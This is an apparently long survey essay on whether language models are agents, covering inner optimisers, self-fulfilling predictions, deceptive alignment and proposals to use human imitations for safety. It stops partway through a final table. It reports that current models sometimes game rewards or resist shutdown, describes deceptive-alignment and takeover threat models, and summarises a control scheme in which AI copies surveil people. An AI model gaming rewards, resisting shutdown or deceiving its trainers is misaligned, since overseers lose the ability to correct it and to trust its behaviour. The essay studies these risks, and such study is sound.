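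Janus also considered the view that the network is an agent that cares only about playing roles. Branwen had said that anyone who uses GPT for long enough begins to think of it this way. Janus saw no need to assume such an agent, and compared the idea to saying that physics is an agent that cares about obeying the laws of physics. Assuming one could also lead to bad predictions about GPT. An agent that valued correct prediction should try to make text easier to predict, improve itself, and avoid being shut down. Janus expected none of this from GPT, because training never sampled its output or scored it on the output's consequences.

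These predictions are at least partly testable. Researchers could check whether a model steers its stories toward predictable text more than its training stories would lead them to expect. Repetition alone wouldn't prove such steering, since always picking the most likely token also makes a model repeat itself.

In the appendix, Branwen accepted Janus's description and defended it. Janus had called the role-playing agent an "epicycle", one of the extra circles that astronomers once added to keep the Earth at the centre of the planets' motion. Branwen replied that the idea was more like putting the Sun at the centre, which seemed strange at first but made everything simpler. Branwen thought it was true and useful to say that GPT tries to play its roles, just as it is to say that a river tries to minimise its energy.

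Branwen's comparison of GPT to a river narrows the disagreement with Janus. A river doesn't try to bring on more rain so that it can keep flowing. If GPT wants to play roles only in the sense that a river wants to reach the sea, it has no reason to resist shutdown or tamper with its prompts, and Janus and Branwen expect the same behaviour from it. Whether to call it an agent is then a choice of words. The same is true of whether Harker is an agent or only a simulation of one, as long as both sides agree about what he will say and what would happen if his words reached a real person.

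Janus and Branwen differ more in what they warn against. Janus worried that people would misjudge predictors by treating them as agents, while Branwen worried that people would use words like "simulator" to reassure themselves that a model is a harmless tool.

### From many characters to one

In 2020, GPT-3 would write as whatever character the prompt suggested. Companies have since trained their models to play mostly one character, a helpful assistant, and the debate is now about what that character is.

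nostalgebraist (2025), in *the void*, argued that developers had specified this character very thinly and left models to fill in the rest, partly from what people write about language models. In the comments on *the void*, nostalgebraist kept Janus's distinction, writing that "the LLM is a simulator while the character is a simulacrum". It follows that developers shouldn't teach the assistant to think of itself as a next-token predictor. That description fits the network better than the character, and it encourages a character who believes it merely predicts and has no real preferences. nostalgebraist wanted developers to accept that they were writing a person, and to write a good one.

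One commenter doubted that the character a model learns is the one its developers describe. Current models sometimes game their rewards or resist shutdown, but when asked, the assistant says it wouldn't resist shutdown. In April 2026 nostalgebraist reported that assistant characters seemed to be getting less coherent, though the post's title calls these subjective observations.

Some users found characters that nobody had designed. In early 2025, people talking to a particularly flattering version of GPT-4o became convinced that they had "awakened" someone, often named Nova. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, considers these awakenings an illusion at best, but accepts that people seem to meet some fairly persistent identity when they talk to ChatGPT or Claude. By contrast, the journalist Benj Edwards, quoted in Willison (2025), called language models "intelligence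 without agency" and described their output as a voice that comes from no one.

Scott Alexander returned to the subject in February 2026 with *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, published on Astral Codex Ten. He argued that people who call a model "just a next-token predictor" are confusing the process that shaped it with what goes on inside it. He compared this to evolution, which shaped people to survive and reproduce, though someone doing a maths problem isn't thinking about sex. He also revisited his 2019 comparison with the predicting brain, and pointed out that people don't experience their thoughts as predictions either.

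Alexander's best evidence is a study by Anthropic of how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. This task is literally next-token prediction. Claude represents its position in the line as a point on a spiral-like curve in six dimensions and compares positions by rotating the curve, rather than looking up which tokens tend to come before a break.

The essay is about thinking and understanding more than agency, but its main point weakens one bad argument against calling a text predictor an agent and one bad argument for it. The fact that the network was trained to predict text doesn't show that Harker's lie involves no planning. It also doesn't show that the network wants to predict, just as the fact that evolution shaped people doesn't show that everyone wants as many children as possible. Researchers have to examine a network or test how it behaves to find out what it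 is doing.

### Where the answers predict different behaviour

Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, ask whether the assistant character is the only source of agency in a modern chatbot. They describe a range of views. At one end, the network has no goals of its own. At the other, it is a "shoggoth", an alien creature that wears the assistant as a mask. Unlike the dispute over the word "agent", these views imply different behaviour. The table applies them to Harker's scene.

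| View | What has goals | What to expect in Harker's scene |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Only the characters | Harker's lines serve Harker, Ruth's serve Ruth, and no other aim runs through the scene |
| Router | The characters, plus a simple mechanism that chooses among them | Everyone behaves in character, but the scene favours characters that training rewarded, such as ones who keep the user reading |
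| Shoggoth | The network itself | Some lines serve an aim that belongs to neither Harker nor Ruth nor the kind of author who would write them |

An aim that runs through the scene could also belong to an imagined author. If Harker keeps failing, the model may be writing a story in which crime doesn't pay. An aim that persisted across unrelated texts and that no likely author shared would be better evidence for the shoggoth view.

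Marks and colleagues think most of a chatbot's agency probably comes from its characters. Pretraining already teaches a network to model people with all sorts of goals, and it can easily learn to be an assistant by reusing this ability. But they say that much more training by reward could create goals outside any character, as it does in programs that learn Go from scratch. Developers scaled up such training in 2025, and Marks and colleagues didn't find that the assistant's character became any less useful for predicting behaviour.

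Researchers also looked at what trained models do outside conversations. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it treated the request as part of a programming file and continued the file instead of writing a poem, much as a model with only pretraining would. This counts against a strong version of the shoggoth view, because the model showed no sign of a goal when it was not acting as the assistant.

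Another experiment is harder to explain. The prompt contained a user's message offering one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip. Heads meant calculating the odds of rolling a seven with two dice, and tails meant writing a program to poison a city's water supply. The message stopped just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions, which varied the tasks and which side of the coin went with which, the model tended to predict the outcome that led to the task it preferred.

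The next word was part of the user's turn, so the assistant's preferences were affecting text that the assistant wasn't supposed to be writing. That looks like an agent steering events, but training on many ordinary requests could instead have taught the network to predict conversations in which users give the assistant harmless work.

Before its later training, the same model usually gave each result a probability of around 50%. GPT-2 and the GPT-3 of 2020 also had only pretraining, so this half of the experiment is the one relevant to the 2019 argument. It favours those who saw no agent behind the text.

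## Could a text predictor acquire goals of its own during training?

Pretraining rewards a network for predicting text without specifying how. In 2019 and 2020, alignment writers described two ways a system trained only to predict might still become dangerous. Training might create a goal-seeking process inside the network. Or, if the predictions could affect the world, the system might come to favour predictions that make themselves true.

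### A planner inside the predictor

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* defines an optimiser as something that searches for ways to reach a goal. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimiser, because the person who designed it did the searching. A trained network could be like the bottle cap, using rules of thumb that happen to predict well, or it could run a search of its own.

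The objective of such a search can differ from the one used in training. The paper illustrates this with evolution, as Alexander later did, and with an agent in a maze. The agent gets a reward for reaching a door, and every door in training is red. It might learn to look for doors or for red things, and its training score would be the same either way. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, an agent that had learned to look for red things would navigate skilfully to a red object instead of a door.

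For a text predictor, the argument goes like this:

1. Some text is hard to predict without planning, such as the moves of a strong chess player.
2. Training may therefore produce a network that searches for good plans.
3. The search needs an objective, but training only ensures that this objective leads to good predictions on the training text.
4. On unfamiliar text, the same objective may lead to something else.

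*Risks from Learned Optimization* said that the systems of 2019 did not produce dangerous inner optimisers, and that researchers understood very little about what would produce them. Its examples of networks that search came from reinforcement learning, though it said that any sufficiently flexible learned system could in principle do the same.

### Copying a planner imperfectly

David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, had raised a similar worry about imitation in January 2019, a month before GPT-2. *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* argues that human decisions come partly from planning, so a flexible model trained to reproduce them should learn to plan. The model won't learn exactly the process that people use, so it might plan for something people don't want and pursue things that help with almost any goal, such as resources.

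As an example, Krueger suggested that a model might learn to plan without learning when to stop. People plan only so far ahead and care only so much about any one result, so someone organising a Saturday dinner stops once they have ordered the food. Such a model would keep looking for ways to make the dinner more certain to succeed. Krueger was unsure how much this mattered. The model might imitate people closely enough for its mistakes to be harmless, or developers might choose a kind of model that can't easily plan.

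Later in 2019, Krueger discussed this with Michael Cohen, who had proposed building AI by imitating people. Cohen at first thought Krueger was worried that a model would plan as people do but for a slightly wrong goal, which Cohen didn't think would be catastrophic. Krueger explained that he meant a model might plan far better than any human, because planning without human limits is probably simpler to describe.

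Simplicity matters because a learner has to choose among explanations that fit its data. One way to favour simpler explanations is to halve an explanation's starting weight for each extra bit needed to describe it. If the limits on human planning took 20 extra bits to describe, the unlimited planner would start out about a million times as plausible as the human one.

Cohen replied that the evidence would quickly overturn this advantage. For most goals, an unlimited planner would try to take over the world, which the people in the data never do. Smaller differences would also add up, because the odds double in the human planner's favour each time a person does something twice as likely under it as under the unlimited planner. Twenty such observations cancel the head start, and another twenty make the human planner a million times as plausible. Cohen agreed that an imitator should contain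 an optimiser, since people are optimisers, but expected it to be as lazy and cautious as they are.

Krueger called this a very good argument, but said he was picturing a neural network, not an ideal Bayesian predictor, which would weigh all the explanations against the evidence. He thought networks often learn through a series of sudden insights. A network might learn to plan before it learned the shortcuts and restrictions of human planning, and it could be dangerous in between.

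For GPT-2 and GPT-3, this dangerous period would probably have been harmless while training continued, because their predictions couldn't affect anything. The risk would be greater if developers stopped training before the network had learned the limits of human planning, and they always stop before it has learned everything. But text so often shows people giving up, forgetting things and settling for less that a network should learn these limits fairly early.

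### Predictions that make themselves true

In *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety* (2019), Steven Byrnes asked whether a predictor might try to make its own task easier, for instance by threatening people until they gave it files containing only zeros. He argued that training doesn't encourage this because it rewards only the accuracy of the current prediction, a point the defender of *Implications of GPT-2* also made. Byrnes's argument assumed that developers choose all the data and its order in advance, then freeze the weights before anyone uses the model.

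He became less confident within weeks. In *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions* (August 2019), he considered a system that sometimes influences what it reads next. Its developers ask it to name a promising material for solar cells, then train it on journal articles about whichever material it names. If articles on pyrite are confusing and articles on hematite are clear, the system might answer "hematite" even though it rates pyrite as the likelier answer, because the text that followed would be easier to predict.

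A commenter called interstice objected that ordinary training doesn't work like this. Suppose the system gives "pyrite" a probability of 60%, and its total penalty is then 3,000 on the pyrite articles, compared with 2,000 on the hematite articles. A system that minimised its total penalty would always output "hematite". But training on the pyrite articles only makes the network better at predicting them, and doesn't lower the probability of the "pyrite" output that led to them.

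Byrnes accepted that the manipulative answer would be a logical mistake, but thought an AI that reasoned by rules of thumb might make it anyway. If such an AI thinks one event is likely and another unlikely, then learns that the first causes the second, it should consider the second more likely. But it might instead decide that the first is less likely, as people sometimes do. Byrnes didn't know whether transformers made this mistake, and hoped somebody would test them.

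That October, Abram Demski published *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a short story about a forecasting machine that might make self-fulfilling prophecies. John Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, replied that a predictor wouldn't do this by default. Maxwell's example is a stock analyst who thinks a company's shares will still be overpriced in a month. If the analyst publishes this forecast, investors will sell and it will be wrong. To avoid embarrassment, the analyst has to look for a forecast that stays true after publication. A predictor lacks this motive and would need extra machinery to carry out the search.

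In the comments, Vanessa Kosoy showed that predictions can become self-fulfilling without any search. Her example has only two possible outcomes and could be applied to banks. Each week, a predictor forecasts whether each of many small banks will survive or fail. When it forecasts survival, 99% of the banks survive. When it forecasts failure, customers rush to withdraw their money and the bank always fails. The predictor estimates how often banks fail and forecasts failure at that rate, without accounting for any effect of its forecasts.

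If it forecasts failure for a fraction *f* of the banks, the fraction that fail is

*f* + 0.01 × (1 − *f*)

If *f* starts at 0.5, then 50.5% of the banks fail. If the predictor retrains on these results, it forecasts failure 50.5% of the time, and slightly more banks fail the next week. After 100 rounds of retraining it forecasts failure for about 82% of the banks, and after 500 for 99.7%. By then its forecasts are almost perfect. If it had always forecast survival, 99% of the banks would have survived.

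The predictor in this example has no goal and no self-awareness. Its forecasts drift toward disaster because forecasts of failure create more evidence of failure. Demski described a milder version, in which someone often asks the machine what they will do and then does what it predicts. Their behaviour becomes more regular, which makes the machine more accurate, though nobody intended this.

Lukas Finnveden, who later extrapolated GPT-3's test scores, attributed much of his disagreement with Maxwell to different assumptions about training. Maxwell was thinking of training on fixed data, while Finnveden had in mind a machine that makes forecasts about the real world and then learns from what happens.

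| Training set-up | Can a prediction affect the data used to score it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed text, with the weights frozen afterwards, as for GPT-2 and GPT-3 | No | No reward for self-fulfilling predictions |
| Repeated retraining on events that earlier predictions influenced | Yes | Predictions can drift, as with the banks |
| Random changes to the model, with the most accurate versions kept | Yes | Versions that make their own predictions come true have an advantage |
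| Reinforcement learning with a reward for accurate forecasts | Yes | Training directly rewards self-fulfilling predictions |

The second set-up, training on fixed text, can resemble the first over several generations of language models. A model can't affect its data within one training run, but some of that data may come from earlier models or from people who read their output. This makes some drift possible, though each model's output has a small influence on the whole web.

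Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization*, suggested in reply to Maxwell that if the training data describe the predictor, the network may represent its way of making predictions twice, once in the machinery that makes them and once in its knowledge of the world. He said that because training tends to favour simpler networks, the two might merge, and the network would in effect recognise itself. Maxwell answered that people don't automatically understand brains just because they have one. A network would first have to identify its own workings as one of the things described in its training data, he argued, and the two didn't settle the question.

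### Did GPT-3 look ahead?

GPT-3 made the idea of an inner optimiser easier to test. In August 2020, Demski considered experiments in which agents trained by reinforcement learning kept improving at a task after researchers had frozen their weights. Some people took this as a sign that the agents contained their own learning algorithms. GPT-3 also improved with more examples in its prompt, yet few people had drawn the same conclusion about it. Demski thought that text prediction only sounded more harmless, and saw no reason for a learner inside a language model to be any less of an agent.

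Demski also explained how such improvement might come from something much simpler. Suppose that the longer it has rained, the more likely it is to rain the next day. A frozen model that has already learned this pattern will predict rain better as it sees more rainy days, without learning anything new about the weather. If the patterns become more varied, the model has to recognise more of them, and at some point it starts to look like a general learning algorithm. He couldn't say where GPT-3 fell on this scale.

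Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, thought the reinforcement learning experiments were practically no evidence of search, because an agent that tries several slot machines and settles on the best is responding to its observations, much as a program that plays table tennis responds to the ball. Demski eventually called the evidence small, though he still came to expect goal-seeking processes to be a common problem. Hubinger thought language modelling had everything needed to produce inner optimisers, because a model has to infer from the prompt what a person is trying to do and then do it.

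Part of the difficulty was defining "inner optimiser". Demski distinguished a process that compares possible plans from one that steers by simple rules, as a thermostat does. In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, he later argued that the term shouldn't apply only to processes that search explicitly, because a system of rules could be just as dangerous if it steered well enough.

In September 2020, Maxwell suggested that training might teach GPT to do something like beam search internally. Beam search extends several possible continuations word by word and keeps only the most probable. If the next line of a poem could end in "orange" or "marigold", "orange" may seem likelier at first, but a poet would probably avoid it because it is hard to rhyme. A model that looked ahead could predict this. The danger was that a network that had learned to search for rhymes or chess moves might use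 the same ability to plan something harmful.

nostalgebraist doubted that this would help much with prediction. Text soon becomes unpredictable, like the weather, because writers usually want to tell readers something they couldn't have guessed. Krueger was also sceptical. The correct probability for the next word already takes every possible continuation into account, so a model that knew it would gain nothing from a search. He allowed that a network might use something like beam search to estimate that probability, but wasn't worried unless its planning began to involve people or hardware outside the program.

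Looking ahead is also different from pursuing a goal. Byrnes had pointed out that a model must partly predict the next noun to choose between "a" and "an". But as in Harker's scene, a good predictor weights possible futures by how likely they are, whereas a planner selects the one it prefers.

In 2025, Anthropic found good evidence that a language model can plan ahead. Its researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, representations of "rabbit" and "habit" were active, and it then wrote a line ending in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the representation of "rabbit", the line ended in "habit". When they added a representation of "green", the model wrote a different line that led up to "green".

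This supports Maxwell's suggestion that models plan rhymes, though it doesn't show that they use beam search. It also reveals an exception to nostalgebraist's comparison with the weather, since the last word of a line in a rhyming poem can be easier to predict than the words before it.

The experiment is weaker evidence about GPT-2 and GPT-3, because Claude 3.5 Haiku had further training after learning to predict text. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes all leading language models as reinforcement-learning agents that developers keep close to a purely predictive model. Claude could have learned to plan rhymes during pretraining, since poets do it, or from later rewards for good answers. To find out which, researchers would have to run the same experiment on the model before its later training. The plan found in Claude also lasted for one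 line and served the poem, so it isn't evidence of a goal that the network carries from one text to another.

### The case that imitation is safe

Cohen returned to the subject with Marcus Hutter, a researcher at Google DeepMind, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025). They argue that an advanced system trained to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, they write, and very few would let everyone die if they had it, so a system that did both would be a very bad imitation of a person.

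They then answer six arguments for danger. Two come from Eliezer Yudkowsky, and the others from Christiano, Krueger, Branwen, and Hubinger and his co-authors.

| Argument | Source | The worry | Cohen and Hutter's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Director | Yudkowsky, 2008 | A process that decides what to think about might seize resources to predict better | Its choices have only ever affected the current computation, so it has no reason to consider the outside world as something it can change |
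| Cartesian Demon | Christiano, 2016 | The predictor might believe that intelligent beings are sending its data, and copy harmful "mistakes" they put in | An explanation without these beings is simpler |
| Simplicity of Optimality | Krueger, 2019 | Perfect planning may be simpler to learn than human planning | Human behaviour looks nothing like perfect planning |
| Character Destiny | Branwen, 2022 | The model might continue a story in which an AI takes over the world | A human author wouldn't know how to take over the real world |
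| Rational Subroutine | Yudkowsky, 2023 | The ability to simulate human planning might start making plans of its own | Working out a plan doesn't carry it out |
| Deceptive Alignment | Hubinger and co-authors, 2019 | An inner planner might predict well in training so that it can pursue its own goal later | It would have no reason to believe it was in training, and training would wear it away |

An earlier version of the paper was already circulating when Vasco Grilo (2024) shared it on the Effective Altruism Forum. There, a commenter named Matthew agreed with the conclusion but thought the opening argument was weak. Matthew argued that people may have failed to take over the world because they couldn't, not because they didn't want to, and that nobody has data on what a person would do with that much power. Matthew thought imitators would be safe mainly because they wouldn't be so powerful.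 Grilo replied that most people lose interest in gaining more wealth and power beyond some point, and that a good imitator would too.

Matthew's objection is strong. An imitator can learn from text how people behave with the powers they have, but it has to extrapolate how they would behave with powers nobody has had. The extrapolation may well be harmless, but the historical record isn't enough to establish that.

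Cohen and Hutter's answer to Krueger develops what Cohen said in 2019. They argue that a model has to explain all its data, and that an assumption that people plan like humans in most situations but perfectly in a few would be oddly complicated. They also consider whether a network might learn an explanation that is nearly right. If a small change would improve its predictions, they say, an advanced learning algorithm will probably make it.

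This is convincing about where training should end up, but it doesn't fully answer Krueger's point about the stages along the way. Training also does little to correct mistakes about rare situations, since those mistakes barely affect the loss. But Krueger's argument then requires a planner that closely imitates human limits almost everywhere and drops them in a few rare cases, which is more complicated than the simple, unlimited planner he started with.

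Deceptive alignment is harder to rule out with behavioural evidence, because a deceptive planner would behave well throughout training. Cohen and Hutter say it would have to know that it is a program, that its predictions determine how training changes its weights, and that people will later use it in the world. It would imitate people accurately to keep its goal from changing, then act on that goal after training.

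Cohen and Hutter doubt that a predictor would form these beliefs. It needs to understand the world to predict what people write, but it doesn't need to think of itself as able to affect that world. In training, its outputs never have any visible effect, so the simplest assumption is that nothing it does matters after the current prediction.

Hubinger's earlier reply to Maxwell is a reason for caution. Web training data describes how people train and use language models, and a model may be able to infer that the descriptions apply to itself. Pretraining does little to encourage this inference but doesn't prevent it, and Byrnes thought a capable enough system might make it simply by looking for patterns in everything it had learned. Cohen and Hutter show that such self-knowledge is unnecessary for prediction, which makes it less likely but not impossible.

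They also argue that a deceptive network would need one part that predicts what people do and another that decides whether to output the prediction. During training, the second part would always have to output yes, and as they put it, "A rock could do that." Training should therefore repurpose its weights for something more useful. Even if the two parts shared weights, the unused ability should fade, just as a network trained to recognise both pictures and music would get worse at music if it were then trained only on pictures.

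Cohen and Hutter say that this argument isn't conclusive, because it depends on the network's design. It also has a gap, because the loss doesn't push training to either keep or remove a part of the network that makes no difference to the predictions. But GPT-3's training also used weight decay, which gradually shrinks weights that don't help with prediction. Weight decay and the lack of any reward for planning beyond the current text make a lasting deceptive planner unlikely in a model like GPT-3.

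Cohen and Hutter are much more worried about systems trained by reward to plan far ahead. They recommend that regulators restrict those systems and treat imitation learners more leniently. No leading language model would qualify for the lenient treatment, based on how Cohen and colleagues describe these models.

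## What did people hope to gain by imitating humans?

Some of those who thought imitation might be safe also considered how it could be used. In 2019, Gurkenglas suggested that a successor to GPT-2 could solve the alignment problem by imitating AI safety researchers. Michael Cohen asked in *Just Imitate Humans?* (2019) whether imitated people could stop anyone from building a dangerous AI. Christiano had already written about the promise of copying people and why it is harder to define than it sounds.

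*How common is imitation?* (Christiano, 2016) called imitation a dominant way of training machine learning systems, with reinforcement learning as an exception, though few researchers thought of their work in those terms. Object recognition systems copy the people who label pictures, and translation systems copy human translators. Christiano didn't expect larger imitators to become dangerous. He thought they might stop working, in which case developers would replace them or add something else.

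### The copycat and the blocks

In *Against mimicry*, Christiano considered a "copycat", an AI that predicts what its user would do and then does it. The attraction is that it won't scheme to take over the world unless its user would. Christiano saw ways around the most obvious difficulties. A user can't be in the AI's situation, but can operate the same machine by remote control while the AI learns. If the user is bad at the task, an earlier AI can help, and the new one can learn to imitate the pair.

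He thought another problem was much more serious. Suppose a person is showing a robot how to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and knocks the pile over the other 5%. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over exactly as a person does. A robot that always knocks them over matches the person 5% of the time, while one that always stacks them slowly never matches. By many natural measures of similarity, then, the best imitation is to fail every time, even though the person wants the robot to succeed slowly.

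A language model can face the same problem. A textbook may print the answer to a long calculation without the working. If a model can find the answer only by writing out the steps, training pushes it to guess instead, because the next words on the page are the answer and writing the steps won't lower its loss.

Christiano concluded that a machine that imitates its user is not guaranteed to do only what the user would do. One remedy was to have people rate how well the machine's actions reproduce the intended behaviour, and to train it to get high ratings. Chatbots are now trained in roughly this way. But this brings back maximisation, which imitation was supposed to avoid, so Christiano still thought it worth trying to repair imitation. In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, he looked for a method suited to machines that are very powerful in some ways and worse than people in others.

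Cohen, who read both pieces in 2019, was less troubled. He argued that an imitator would still learn whatever human behaviour it could, and that wanting it to finish the job in its own way is just wanting a safe AI that does more than imitate. That's fair, but the guarantee still fails, because a robot that always drops the blocks isn't behaving like its user either.

### A team of simulated researchers

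*Implications of GPT-2*, the post that started the 2019 argument about whether a text predictor tries to minimise its loss, proposed using one to imitate the human in a Turing test. People post transcripts of Turing tests and stories about them on the web, so a good enough language model should be able to predict what the human would say next. A judge would type one half of the conversation and the model would write the other. If the judge couldn't tell the model from a person, Gurkenglas wrote, people could immediately build an HCH of AI safety researchers.

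Gurkenglas didn't spell out that step, but presumably the prompt would introduce the speaker as a safety researcher and the judge would ask research questions. HCH lets each simulated researcher consult others. Suppose the first splits a question into three smaller ones and passes each to another simulated researcher, who does the same, down to five levels below the first. That makes 364 conversations. Since training a model takes far more computing than generating text with it, anyone who could afford to train the model could probably afford the conversations. Gurkenglas thought such a team would solve the alignment problem if people could solve it at all.

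A defender of the post explained that the intelligence would come from learning to predict web text. The web contains both clever and foolish writing, so a model predicts better if it can tell how intelligent the author is. A weak model continuing a clever speaker's words will use buzzwords and sound as if it is "trying to be Deeply Wise", while a strong model will say something clever. Gurkenglas liked the idea because it would be a source of superintelligence that "doesn't automatically run into utility maximizers". Each simulated researcher would only answer a question, as a person would, and nobody would have to write down a goal for the whole team and hope it was right.

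One commenter doubted that GPT-2 was much of a step in this direction. They expected it to fail at least one time in five when asked for the median of a short list such as 9, 2, 1, 6, 8 (which is 6). Someone replied that you could always take the answer to which the model gives a probability of more than half, so a model that gave the right answer 80% of the time would give it every time. This works for a median, which has one right answer. It doesn't help with a research plan, because even a good plan can be worded in thousands of ways, none of which gets anywhere near half the probability.

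Errors would also matter more in HCH than in a single conversation. If an answer depends on ten smaller answers and each is right 80% of the time, all ten are right only about 11% of the time. The simulated researchers could check each other's work, but they all come from the same model, so they may miss the same errors.

Some of Yudkowsky's doubts about Christiano's methods apply here too. In *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* (2018), he considered a system made of imitated people who each work for at most a day. He asked how they could invent an advanced mathematical technique if none of them had time to learn the mathematics behind it. If they did it by following procedures they didn't understand, he argued, their good intentions wouldn't make the result safe, because none of them could tell what it was for. Christiano replied that he and Yudkowsky disagreed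 about how far people can divide up thinking, and that he wanted to settle the question by experiment.

Yudkowsky also pointed out that passing a Turing test rules out only the flaws that a human judge can detect. A judge may well notice that a simulated researcher doesn't talk like a person. It is much harder to notice a subtle flaw in its plan for aligning an AI, and Gurkenglas's proposal depends on that ability.

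### Recording a household

Cohen imagined recording people specifically to train a program to imitate them. A group lives in a house with a computer that shows them pictures, videos and sound, and they respond at the keyboard. What they type counts as their actions, and everything between one action and the next counts as an observation. The program learns the group's policy, meaning the probability of each action given what came before. Once the policy is accurate enough, the operators freeze it and run many copies at high speed. Neither Cohen's post nor the long discussion beneath it mentions GPT-2.

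Cohen hoped that the copies could support a "singleton", a single power strong enough to stop anyone from building an unfriendly AI. Their jobs might include writing code, making money, hacking, watching computers and people for signs of trouble, and managing other copies. He wanted to record happy people who earnestly tried to follow instructions. These people could take turns at the computer, so that whoever was on duty was rested. A commenter worried that a copy would be in situations no person had been in, unable even to get a hug. Cohen answered that this was why it would imitate a household.

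No copy would be cleverer than the people it came from. But if each one thought 50 times as fast as a person and never stopped, it would do 438,000 hours of thinking in a year, as much as someone working 2,000 hours a year does in 219 years. A thousand copies could finish a job that would take 100 people 20 years in a little over three days, if the job divided up perfectly. Speed would help even with jobs that can't be divided. For example, a proof that would take one mathematician 20 years would take one copy about a month. Neither speed nor numbers would shorten the wait for a chemical reaction to finish or for a customer to reply.

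Cohen was pretty sure that seven billion copies would be enough, since each could watch one person. He thought 1,000 might be enough, and wondered whether ten could earn the money to pay for more. He didn't estimate how long it would take the number of copies to double, but if ten copies doubled in number every month, they would pass 1,000 in seven months and seven billion in about two and a half years.

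### Asking the household when in doubt

Wei Dai, a long-time LessWrong writer, pressed Cohen for details over many comments, and Cohen described a version that keeps learning while it works. Before each action, the AI estimates how much it would learn from seeing what the people do next. If the estimate is above a small limit ε, the people choose the action; otherwise the AI chooses for them.

This rule limits how wrong the AI can be when it acts alone. The AI considers many hypotheses about the people and combines their predictions. The amount it expects to learn is the average distance between each hypothesis's prediction and the combined one, weighted by how probable the AI thinks each hypothesis is. The true hypothesis can't contribute more than the total, so

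error ≤ ε / *p*

where *p* is the probability the AI gives to the true hypothesis. The error is the average extra loss from using the AI's probabilities in place of the true ones. If ε is 0.001 nats and *p* is 0.1, the error is at most 0.01 nats per action.

The guarantee holds only if the true hypothesis is on the AI's list. An ordinary neural network doesn't keep a list of hypotheses with probabilities, and Cohen said there was no obvious way to extract the equivalent from one.

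Speed was another difficulty, because people couldn't read everything a much faster copy had done since they last stepped in. They might review only its last 100 actions or so. Dai pointed out that a perfect imitation of those people would therefore act like a programmer with amnesia, who has notes but no memories of the work. Cohen agreed, but added that one action could be a large chunk of a program. He had already withdrawn his suggestion that the copies could learn new skills from a textbook. The lack of memory would also keep a copy from getting far with a proof that takes 20 years of human work, however fast the copy thought.

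### Would the copies come too late?

Dai's main objection was that accurate copies of people should come later than other equally capable programs. Very few programs as capable as a person are accurate copies of one, so finding a copy should take more computing than finding some other capable program, as well as expensive recordings of people. Dai cited Yudkowsky, who had argued in 2018 that exact imitation is harder than superior ability. For example, a person is much smarter than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. Yudkowsky liked the idea of an exact copy, since it would be as trustworthy as the person copied, but thought that any AI able to make one would already be a superintelligence. Christiano agreed that his methods couldn't rely on perfect imitation.

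Cohen replied that a dangerous AI would have to model people too. He called the training needed to predict people *h*, and the extra training needed to take over the world *d*. A dangerous AI would need *h* + *d*, while an imitator would need only *h*, so with equal resources the imitator would come first.

But this assumes that a dangerous AI has to predict people as well as an imitator does. Dai thought a rough model might be enough. If the rough model takes 30 units, a dangerous AI arrives at 40, long before an imitator. Cohen conceded that a chess program needs no model of people and a self-driving car needs only a coarse one, but he maintained that an AI taking over the world must predict how people would respond and work out how to fool them. Dai answered that it might need to know little more about people's values than that they differ from its own and that people will probably resist.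 An imitator also has to learn people's quirks and biases, and even which pictures trigger which memories.

Dai's argument is stronger than Cohen's. Cohen's ordering depends on the AI having to outwit people at their own level, but an AI could do enormous damage by hacking or engineering with only a crude idea of how its victims think. Dai also noted that careless developers could earn money sooner by selling AI for jobs that don't require modelling people, and could use the money to expand.

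In *Six AI Risk/Strategy Ideas* (August 2019), Dai summed up the commercial problem by calling human imitations "faster and cheaper than humans but not smarter". Dai suggested combining them with oracles, so that the imitated people could ask a separate predictor what would happen if they took a certain action, then decide for themselves. Cohen had no objection and said the household could have a second computer to consult. Despite these doubts, Dai thought imitation was no worse than other approaches to safety and worth including among them.

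Cohen's prediction about the order of events has held up better than the one about the outcome. Rough imitation of human writing did arrive before any AI that could take over the world, but it wasn't the accurate, trustworthy copy that Cohen and Dai had in mind. Developers soon trained these models further with rewards to make them more useful, under the kind of competitive pressure Dai had described.

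### Could anyone trust that many people?

Even a perfect copy would be only as safe as a person. The commenter shminux wrote that people are reasonably harmless when they have little power over others, but that this changes quickly when they gain a lot. Cohen's copies would have a lot of power, and shminux expected them to become a clique hostile to real people. Dai shared the concern that a copy managing other copies might develop ambitions of its own. It might also infer from the strange messages it received that it was a copy and that the childhood it remembered had happened to someone else, and the recordings would contain no example of how a person reacts to learning this.

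Cohen considered these dangers small next to those of other kinds of AI. He suggested asking whether the real people would try to take over the world if the operators called them in to choose the next action. If they wouldn't, accurate copies wouldn't either. He also thought the operators could keep control, in an arrangement he called "a dictator's dream", because they would decide what the copies saw, could watch everything they did, and could make them happy with little computing power.

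The comparison with the real household works for ordinary tasks, but less well for a copy that really runs a police force of billions, because a person at a keyboard in a house doesn't have that power, even if they read on the screen that they do. If the operators do keep control, they become the people with too much power, which Dai thought might corrupt them. Cohen himself worried that the copies might experience being imprisoned, though he thought choosing the training data carefully could prevent this.

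Cohen and Hutter later made a more modest case for imitators, which no longer gives them the job of restraining dangerous AI.

### Web text in place of recordings

Cohen agreed that his plan would take an enormous amount of observation, "although we could start now". By a rough calculation, a household that types 40 words a minute for eight hours a day produces about 25,000 tokens daily, or nine million a year. A thousand households would have to type for about 33 years to match the 300 billion tokens that GPT-3 trained on. Dai was right that recordings of people are expensive, but people had already put a vast amount of writing on the web for other reasons.

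| | Cohen's households | Web text |
|---|---|---|
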